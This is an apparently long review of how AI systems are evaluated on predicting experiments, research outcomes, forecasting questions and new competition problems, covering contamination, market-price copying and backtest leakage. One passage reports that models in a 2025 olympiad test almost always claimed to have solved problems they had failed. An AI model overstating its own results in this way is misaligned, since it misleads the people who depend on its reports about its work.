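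The team described a hypothetical respondent to GPT-4, gave it the experimental material and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for many respondents, averaged the answers in each group and used the difference between the averages as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.85 across all the experiments, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It was 0.90 for the unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Accuracy did not drop on these studies, as it should have if GPT-4 had been reproducing published results from its training data.

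The same group has since published a larger version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026), which covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The group again found high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 was about as accurate as many human forecasts pooled together, and open-weight models also did well.

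A high correlation leaves room for large errors, though. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every prediction is double the true effect. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 similarly predicted effects around twice their real size. A researcher could use it to choose the more promising of two messages, but not to decide whether either is worth the cost of a campaign.

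The correlation was also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments against each other. This may be because a model can raise its score in the main collection by recognizing which experiments produce large effects, even if it cannot rank the treatments within each one. Predicting a megastudy depends more on that ranking. Expert forecasters were about as accurate as GPT-4 on the megastudies.

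Accurate predictions of effects also don't mean that simulated people resemble real ones. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that AI-generated survey respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Errors can matter less in an experiment, because an error that affects both experimental groups equally disappears when one group's average is subtracted from the other's.

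These predictions take more judgement when the results are surprising. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, tested GPT-4 on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts. The experts had evidently learned enough from earlier work to predict most of the pattern, and GPT-4 had probably absorbed much of the same knowledge. The experiment therefore offered few chances for GPT-4 to be right where the experts were wrong. The task was not trivial, though, since the correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

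### Predicting which research idea will work

A more demanding test would use ideas that experts find hard to judge. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) built one from AI research. Each question describes two methods for the same goal, such as getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The descriptions leave out the results. The team took the pairs from conference papers and dropped ties and any pair with fewer than three benchmarks.

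The main test has 1,585 pairs. In each pair, at least one method was published after June 1, 2024, the cutoff the team gives for GPT-4.1. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that searches for relevant papers from before the cutoff. This system picked the winner 77% of the time. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did about the same.

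Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the two methods in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. They describe those untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model that guessed afresh each time would be right on only 25% of the pairs. The 51.9% score may therefore reflect some real ability mixed with a tendency to favour whichever method came first. Still, such a low score makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 had simply memorized the results.

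The team also gave 45 pairs from language research to 25 experts, five for each of five topics. A majority of the topic's five experts chose correctly on 22 pairs, and the system chose correctly on 29. Counting only the best expert on each topic, picked after the results were known, raised the experts' total to just 27. The experts spent about nine minutes on each answer, far less than most researchers would spend before committing months to an idea. But the comparison does show that most people in the field could not guess the answers to these questions, unlike those in the experiment on emotions.

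A cutoff date also does not correct for the fact that researchers mostly publish methods that worked. Each pair comes from a single paper, so the paper's own method will often be the winner, and a model could score well by learning to recognize which description is of the new method. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing the description of each older method from the paper that introduced it. They also checked the system's accuracy separately for pairs where the newer method won and pairs where it lost, and found little difference.

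They then had a language model suggest other superficial features the system might be using, such as more complicated mathematics, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system seems to rely on such features somewhat, but it keeps most of its accuracy without them.

Unpublished ideas are a cleaner test because nobody has selected them for success. Wen and colleagues took 35 from an earlier study, in which human experts had proposed about half the ideas and an AI agent the rest. Other researchers had carried out every idea, whether or not it looked promising, and none had appeared online. The team paired each idea with the standard method it was meant to improve on. Removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system picked the better performer in 21 of them (63.6%).

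That is well below 77%, and someone tossing a coin would get 21 or more right about 8% of the time. It is also unclear how often the new idea beat the standard method. If it usually lost, a system that always predicted that the new idea would lose would also do well. The test is small because carrying out each idea took an average of 103 hours, or about 3,600 hours for all 35.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later reported that smaller models with this kind of training match or beat leading models without it, but it did not settle how well they do on unpublished ideas. Its data come from public leaderboards for language tasks, and the paper acknowledges that it has not yet shown how much the predictions would help a researcher choose what to work on.

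Neither system has to explain its choices. Wen and colleagues trained the version of GPT-4.1 that scored 77% only on which method had won. When they trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, using reasoning it had produced itself, its accuracy fell to about 48%. The 77% version may have picked up something like a researcher's intuition, but it cannot explain why an idea will fail, and such explanations are a large part of what scientists value in each other's judgement.

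An earlier neuroscience test shows how much the form of the question matters. Language models had to tell a real abstract from a copy in which a language model had changed the findings. They were correct 81% of the time, compared with 63% for neuroscientists, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than their own task, because even a small model from 2023 with some extra training scored above 80%. The altered copy may simply read less naturally, which a program trained to predict text is well suited to detect.

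### Google's AI co-scientist and the phage tails

Predicting a result from a list of options is easier than coming up with the right explanation from scratch. The best-known claim that an AI system came up with the right explanation for an unpublished finding dates from February 2025 and involves José Penadés's group at Imperial College London.

Penadés's group studies stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A cf-PICI can build its own capsid, the protein shell that holds the DNA, but it needs a phage's tail to inject that DNA into a new cell. Phages usually infect only a narrow range of bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs turned up in very different species. In experiments it had not yet published, the group had found that cf-PICIs can attach to tails from many kinds of phage, and that the tail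 determines which bacteria they can enter.

The group asked Google's AI co-scientist the question. In this system, several copies of the Gemini model propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with various phage tails to widen their host range. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

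An important part of the unpublished finding had already appeared in the same group's 2023 paper, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the co-scientist had been given this paper. When the group wrote it, they thought that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. The remaining step was to infer that the elements steal many kinds of tails, and the question of how they came to be in so many species pointed towards that answer.

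Google and Penadés do not really dispute this. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), who introduced the system in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, present the case as an independent rediscovery of an unpublished result, and Google has said that the system drew on decades of open-access research. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had already been published in separate pieces, which the system put together. He saw that as the achievement, since his own group had the same pieces and took years to combine them. Le Page suggests, less flatteringly, that the system may have overlooked the supposed limit on which tails a cf-PICI could use, and so avoided the assumption that had held the scientists back.

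Both accounts fit the evidence, but comparing the co-scientist's two days with the group's years of work is misleading. Much of the group's time went into experiments to show that the answer was true, and the co-scientist did none of those. The co-scientist also offered several other hypotheses. Penadés found them plausible, which does not show that they are correct, and said that his group had begun to investigate one it had never considered.

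A fairer test would give the same documents to microbiologists outside the group and see how many reached the same idea. It would also ask the system again without the 2023 paper. As it stands, the case is good evidence that the system can connect published findings in ways experts find useful, but weak evidence that it can produce an idea the literature does not already suggest.

### New papers as a cheaper substitute

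Few scientists will share their unpublished results, and somebody has to collect and check those they do share. New papers are free and come out every day, so several groups have built tests from papers published after a model's training cutoff. These groups can keep replacing the questions as newer models are trained on the old ones.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ArxivRoll, which automatically turns recent papers into multiple-choice questions. The model being tested must put a passage's shuffled sentences in the right order, identify where removed sentences belong, or choose the passage that comes next. The team makes a new set of questions every six months, uses it once and then publishes it so that others can check the results.

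ArxivRoll also tries to measure how far public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. For a public test and a new test in the same field, the core of its "rugged score" is

2 × (public score − new score) / (public score + new score)

A model that gets 60% on the public test and 30% on the new one would score 0.67. The full formula averages this over several fields and adds a similar comparison for tests that have no counterpart. Liang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign of contamination or of training aimed at the benchmarks. But a public test of school mathematics and a new test of sentence order measure different things, so a model could do worse on the second without either cause. GSM1k avoided this by matching its new problems to the old ones in difficulty.

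Some of ArxivRoll's low scores are probably an artefact of its 50-token limit on answers, which is too short for a model that reasons in writing before it answers. On the sentence-ordering questions, Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 1% and 4% depending on the field, and Qwen3-14B scored around 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got around 30%. Picking one of the four options at random would give about 25%. Ignorance alone is unlikely to put a model so far below chance, so the software probably failed to find an answer in what the first two models wrote.

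Even with a better setup, ArxivRoll would be a weak test of scientific judgement. To put sentences in order, a model only has to follow an argument someone else has made, and words like "therefore" and "second" reveal much of the order.

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing research ability. It uses a language model to find theorems with a single exact answer and turn them into questions. One question is how many triangles there are in a Peisert graph (a type of network) with q points, and the answer is q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. The model being tested also sees the part of the paper before the theorem, and a filter removes questions whose answer appears there.

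Very few theorems fit this format. The software extracted 14,747 theorems from about 4,000 papers posted in 2022 and turned about 2% of them into questions, 280 in all. It has to skip inequalities and theorems whose difficulty lies in the proof. A model can also find the right formula without being able to prove it, for instance by working out a few small cases and spotting the pattern, whereas First Proof gives credit only for a full proof. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, answered 49.1% of the questions from mathematics papers.

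Zhang, Petrui and colleagues looked for contamination by testing three older models on questions from 2022 papers, which the models could have learned from, and on questions from papers posted after the models' cutoffs. The models did better on the newer papers, the opposite of what would be expected if they had memorized the older ones. The team thinks mathematics is unlikely to have become easier in three years. They suggest that the models had learned from a lot of mathematics written shortly before their cutoffs, which made the topics of the new papers familiar.

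If that is right, a cutoff date protects a test less than it appears to. A new paper repeats definitions and background from earlier work, and its main result may come from applying a known method to a slightly different case. Spiesberger and colleagues showed that training on similar problems can raise scores on problems a model has never seen, and research fields regularly produce similar problems.

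In RealMath, o4-mini still answered 21.6% of the questions from computer science papers correctly without the text that came before each theorem, compared with 42.3% when it had the text. Some of those questions used symbols that only the missing text defined, but the model could work out their meaning because researchers in the same area tend to use the same notation for the same things.

Applying known methods to new cases is still a useful skill, but a paper's publication date does not show whether it contains a new idea or a new example of an old one. An expert has to read the earlier papers and judge how far the new result goes beyond them, as Schwartz did for the Möbius band problem. Collecting papers automatically is supposed to avoid this work.

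## Do questions about future events rule out prior knowledge of the answer?

Questions about future events rule out prior knowledge of the answer more completely than new papers do, because a new paper can repeat old ideas, but nobody can have written down the result of an election that has not happened yet. These questions do not rule out knowledge of what people expect to happen, which can be nearly as useful as knowing the answer.

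### From question to score

A forecasting question needs a resolution rule, set in advance, for what counts as each answer, by what date and according to which source. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. It also asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April and later took the answer ($4.103 a gallon) from official energy statistics.

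The organizers collect every forecaster's probability before a deadline, wait for the event and then score the forecasts. Metaculus runs its own bots, programs that forecast without human help. Each one typically searches the news, runs the same prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers. The prompt tells the model to describe how the event might or might not happen, and to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Some questions are never scored. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 in its spring 2026 tournament.

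The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, answering 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, while answering 1 scores 0.30. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% would reward 0.51 and 0.99 equally.

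### ForecastBench and its two-year-old human scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ForecastBench* as a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when forecasts are submitted. They collected human forecasts on 200 of them.

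Each round now has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents on the dollar means traders put the chance at about 36%.

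ForecastBench converts the Brier score to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 0.5 scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings as of September: 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The top score of 68.9 is well above guessing but far below perfect foresight. A forecaster would get the same score by giving a 68.9% chance to every event on a list and seeing all of them happen.

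In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then weighs their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time, so the result is compatible with equal accuracy but does not prove it.

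ForecastBench also has to adjust for question difficulty when comparing AI systems with superforecasters, because the two groups answered different questions at different times. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on July 21, 2024. The AI systems have been answering newer questions ever since.

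On market questions, it does this by subtracting the market's own Brier score. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the market averaged 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the market's average over all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the total to the index:

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) ≈ 75.6

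Cassi's system scored 76.6 at that point. The superforecasters' index had been 80.3 in April, based on the same forecasts. It fell because newer questions had raised the market's average, so index values from different months are not comparable. The adjustment also assumes that beating the market by a given margin is equally hard on old and new questions. Dominus found that this is not true in general, because the average forecaster does better against the market when the market is unsure, but correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' result.

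Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the institute's announcement, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The institute warned that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

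### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions given to the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without access to the professionals' forecasts.

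Metaculus combined the professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, and used each team's median forecast for yes-or-no questions. It chose the bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot could not get onto the team through good luck on the questions used to compare the two teams.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

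score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots score about +18. If they had given 50% and 60% instead, the bots would score −18. Hard questions do not drag the score down, because both teams face them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages for six seasons since 2024:

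| Season | Bots' average score per question | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means, roughly, that the bots gave a 41% chance to an outcome the professionals gave 50%. At −0.26, the bots gave it 49.9%. The summer result, published in December, is a statistical tie, because a gap of that size or larger would appear about 93% of the time if the teams were equally good. Around a hundred questions are too few to detect a small difference, so the result does not show that the teams are exactly equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.87 points in the professionals' favour to 2.37 points in the bots' favour.

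The tie also depends on combining the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08. When forecasters were ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest mainly for people but open to bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first, on August 20, 2026. No AI had won the Cup until that contest finished in September, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

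De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, considers such placings closer to exhibition results than to a strict comparison. Contests can also reward recklessness. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a year's political questions that mostly depend on one evenly balanced election. An honest forecaster allows for both results. A forecaster who treats one result as certain, and adjusts every other answer to match, has about a 50% chance of an excellent total and otherwise gets a terrible one. If many entrants do this, one of the lucky ones is likely to finish first. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning. There is no evidence that the Cup's leading bots did this, but the team comparison is less exposed to the problem because using a median limits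 the effect of individual gambles.

### Borrowed forecasts

Epoch AI describes ForecastBench as having no risk of training contamination, because the outcomes are not yet known. That is true of the answers, but ForecastBench also shows forecasters each market question's price from ten days before the deadline, and a model that repeats this price scores well without doing any forecasting.

Dominus measured how much seeing the market price helps models forecast, using the institute's own baseline models, which it runs both with and without the price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on the index for market questions, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. With it, they scored 68.1. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models made their forecasts worse by departing from it.

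The specialized systems vary in accuracy. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August, 204 did no better than copying would have done. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day of the deadline. This was a slightly harder standard, because that price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen. Of the 527 sets, 442 were significantly worse than the market. A few of that many will look good by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After that correction, none was clearly better than the market.

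Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each beat the market by a margin that would be significant in a single test, and Dominus argues that a single test is fair for these two because others had picked them out beforehand. The superforecasters could also see the market prices, and some mentioned using them.

Two good forecasters with the same information should often agree, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying. But some AI forecasts clearly do depend on the market. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. It also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted the US central bank's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

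Relying on the market is sensible for somebody who just wants a good forecast. To test ability, Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, and giving the system that forecast then does no harm. Metaculus keeps the professionals' forecasts hidden, which stops bots from copying their opponents, but a bot that searches the web may still find a betting price for the same event.

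### Questions that past frequencies can answer

A model can also score well by knowing the base rate, which is how often events of a certain kind happen. If a type of event has a 5% chance, a forecaster who answers 0.05 every time will average a Brier score of 0.0475, with no insight into any particular case. Answering 0.5 every time for events with a 50% chance averages 0.25. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

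Mixing the two types creates another distortion. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the even ones gets an average score of 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but lowers the average on the even ones from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and ranks higher. The first forecaster would be far more useful to someone trying to anticipate wars or financial crises.

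The choice of topics also matters. Of 6,402 questions in an early ForecastBench collection, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict and followed a few fixed templates. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, criticises ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings and Metaculus for asking bots about podcast rankings. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that dataset questions suit language models, which can look up a lot of data quickly, and considers market questions a better test of human-like judgement. Good Judgment doubts this, because one of the institute's examples of a market question, whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, depends largely on climate data.

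Finding the right base rate takes skill, however, and de Neufville now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he once believed. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

Past frequencies help less when the world changes abruptly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Alexander also reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers often need such answers, and a good score on ordinary questions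 does not show that a system can give them.

### Waiting for the answers

Metaculus's spring tournament ran from January 7 to April 15, 2026, but the full analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), didn't appear until September 2. Most of the top independent bots whose makers answered a survey had used GPT-5.4, and First Proof's mathematicians were already trying out GPT-5.5 in late April. The delay also explains why Good Judgment could write in July that Metaculus's professionals had always led the bots "by a large margin", when the bots had almost caught up.

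ForecastBench waits 50 days before it puts a new system on its main leaderboard, though it publishes preliminary rankings after about ten days, based only on dataset questions. Metaculus runs a small bot tournament every two weeks, according to its *FutureEval*. Faster tests have to ask about the near future, when less has time to change. Harford mentions a question about whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030, but today's models will be long out of date by the time anyone can score the answers.

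Researchers can avoid the delay by testing forecasts of events in a simulated world. Alexander describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can continue the same saved game many times to see how often each outcome occurs, or change one thing and measure its effect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) also tests forecasting in a simulated world. The outcomes of such a game cannot be in any model's training data, and they are known within minutes. It is harder to know how far skill at predicting a game carries over to elections or wars.

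### Backtests and hindsight

Most researchers who want quick results use a backtest on events from after the model's training cutoff, as Wen and colleagues did with AI research ideas. Researchers can also repeat the test for each new model. But the outcomes are already on record, and Paleka and colleagues found several ways this can influence the result.

The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose a researcher runs a backtest in 2025 using a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026. If the answer were yes, nobody could have known it in 2025, so a model that knows the date of the test can deduce that the answer is no.

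Paleka and colleagues found the same fault in published tests. One test collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that test resolved early in this way, and in another test at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

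Questions written after the events from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers rarely report what did not happen. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. Simple programs could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly by using patterns in the questions. Companies that fail also tend to drop out of such tests, because the press stops writing about them.

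Web search can also reveal the answer. Forecasting systems need recent news, so researchers let them search the web but limit the results to pages dated before the chosen date. But publishers edit old pages without changing the date, and the sidebar of an old article may show newer headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo, restricting the results to January to September 2024. They got a page dated January that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

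A search restricted to old pages can still reveal information about later events, because today's search engine ranks the results. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster searching in 2018 would probably have seen more ordinary results about the city.

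A model may have information from after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it was unaware of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. Developers also add recent facts to the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. The Claude app's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

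Training a model on past questions can also leak answers. For example, if a model is trained on an election result and then on predicting the earlier primaries, the result gives away the winner of one of them. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but the model then learns to predict only a short way ahead.

Paleka and colleagues did not show that fixing these faults would overturn any published result. Some faults may help all models about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The faults are a bigger problem for claims that a model matches human forecasters, because the humans made their forecasts without hindsight.

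### Making a backtest more reliable

Some remedies are simple. Researchers can use only questions for which every possible answer could already be confirmed on the day of the test, which would exclude the question about the Queen. They can leave a gap of a few months after the model's stated cutoff or, more safely, use only events that happened after its release. They can also repeat the test from several starting dates, so that one lucky bet on an election does not decide the ranking.

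For searches, Paleka and colleagues suggest a frozen collection of reliable, clearly dated documents for each period. A model would search only the collection for the date it is supposed to be forecasting from. The search tool could be an older one, or one that simply matches words, so that today's associations don't affect the order of the results. Either would probably find less relevant material, so a model might do worse than it would have with the tools of the time. The collection also has to consist of pages saved when they were new. If somebody assembles it years later, the choice of pages can reflect what turned out to be important.

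A frozen collection doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The most thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. If all of its training text dates from before 1990, for instance, every later event is a possible test question. Researchers can also score its forecasts for ten or twenty years ahead on the same day, whereas forecasts of truly future events can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

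Such a model is hard to build well. Later text can get into the training data because old books are reprinted with new introductions and digital archives contain wrong dates. Less text survives from earlier periods, so the model will tend to be weaker than a current one, and each new starting date needs another round of training. Post-training is a particular risk because a modern model used to write the practice tasks or example answers can pass on knowledge of later events. The results would come from a specially trained model, so they would be little guide to the commercial systems that people use. Question choice would also remain a problem, because the people writing the questions would still know which events turned out to matter.

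## What do newly written competition problems measure?

Competition problems avoid both the long wait for real events and the hindsight that affects backtests. Their answers already exist, so marking can begin at once, and only the organizers and their helpers know the problems before the day of the contest. This protection is brief because solutions spread online within hours.

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tries to test models in this short clean period by running them between a few hours and a few days after each mathematics contest (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). A company could in theory update its model in that time, but training usually takes much longer. The safest results come from models released before the contest, and the project's leaderboard flags models released afterwards. Some of the best scores are flagged.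 For example, GPT-5 scored 95% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which high-school students took in February, but OpenAI released the model in August.

### Taking the exam or submitting a system

Most contest results come from models taking an exam written for people. This saves testers work, because the organizers have already written and checked the problems. Testers still have to decide how long a model gets, which tools it can use and how many attempts it may make, and these choices can change the score a lot. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, MathArena at first let models run code up to 20 times per problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that raising the limit to 200 increased DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 25% to 50%.

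In other contests, entrants hand over a finished system and the organizers run it. The K Prize, a software repair contest, is the strictest of these because its organizers collect the test problems only after the entry deadline. Nobody knows the problems when the systems are submitted, much as nobody knows the answer to a question about a future event when it is asked.

The AI Mathematical Olympiad, on the data science site Kaggle, instead runs submitted systems offline on existing problems that are kept hidden. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how the company's winning team submitted a model every evening in the final days, waited five hours for its score on 50 problems, and spent the next day adjusting the model. A system without internet access can't look up the answers, but a team that gets a score every night can learn which changes help on those particular problems.

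### From near zero to full marks

In March 2025, leading models already matched top students at contests that ask only for a numerical answer, but they were very bad at proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experienced olympiad mathematicians graded every proof out of seven points. Seven of the eleven models that the team eventually tested averaged less than 5%, and only one of the 168 proofs from those seven models earned full marks.

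Problem 5 shows how far apart the two skills can be. Contestants had to find every positive whole number k for which

(1/(n + 1)) · [C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k]

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. When n is 2, the expression equals (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. One line of arithmetic therefore rules out every odd k, and the natural guess, that every even k works, is correct. Proving it for every n is the hard part.

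One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition, but then gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single, clearly marked answer. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed.

The best score was 30%, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with about 25%. Petrov and colleagues count Gemini 2.5 Pro as available before the problems became public, but Dekoninck and colleagues write that the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%. If Dekoninck and colleagues are right, every score above 5% came from a model whose developer could, in principle, have seen the solutions.

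Four months later, two companies reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants solve six problems over two days. In 2024, Google's systems had earned 28 of the 42 points, but they needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points working in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

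OpenAI announced the same score for an unreleased model. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without internet access or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The IMO certified Google's answers but not OpenAI's, and the grading was disputed. Both systems solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold and five had perfect scores.

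Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. MathArena had each model write 32 proofs per problem, then pick the best by judging a knockout tournament between them. GPT-5 came first with 16 points, three short of a bronze medal. One grader looked at some of the rejected proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection. An IMO score therefore depends heavily on how many attempts a system makes and how well it picks among them.

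Programming contests followed the same course. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), while the best human team solved 11. Teams of three students have five hours to compete. A computer tests each entry on hidden cases, and teams may try again after a wrong answer, with a time penalty. The number of problems solved therefore does not show how many attempts they took.

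In December 2025, the organizers of the Putnam, the leading US mathematics contest for undergraduates, gave MathArena the problems during the contest and had their own graders mark the AI models' proofs. The graders knew that the proofs were written by AI, but not which model wrote each one. A DeepSeek model with software for checking and revising its proofs scored 86%, which would have put it among the top three human contestants.

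By the spring of 2026, AI models had nearly solved the USAMO too. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, although it came out a month after the contest. That delay probably matters little, because GPT-5.4, released in March, the month of the contest, had already scored 95.2%.

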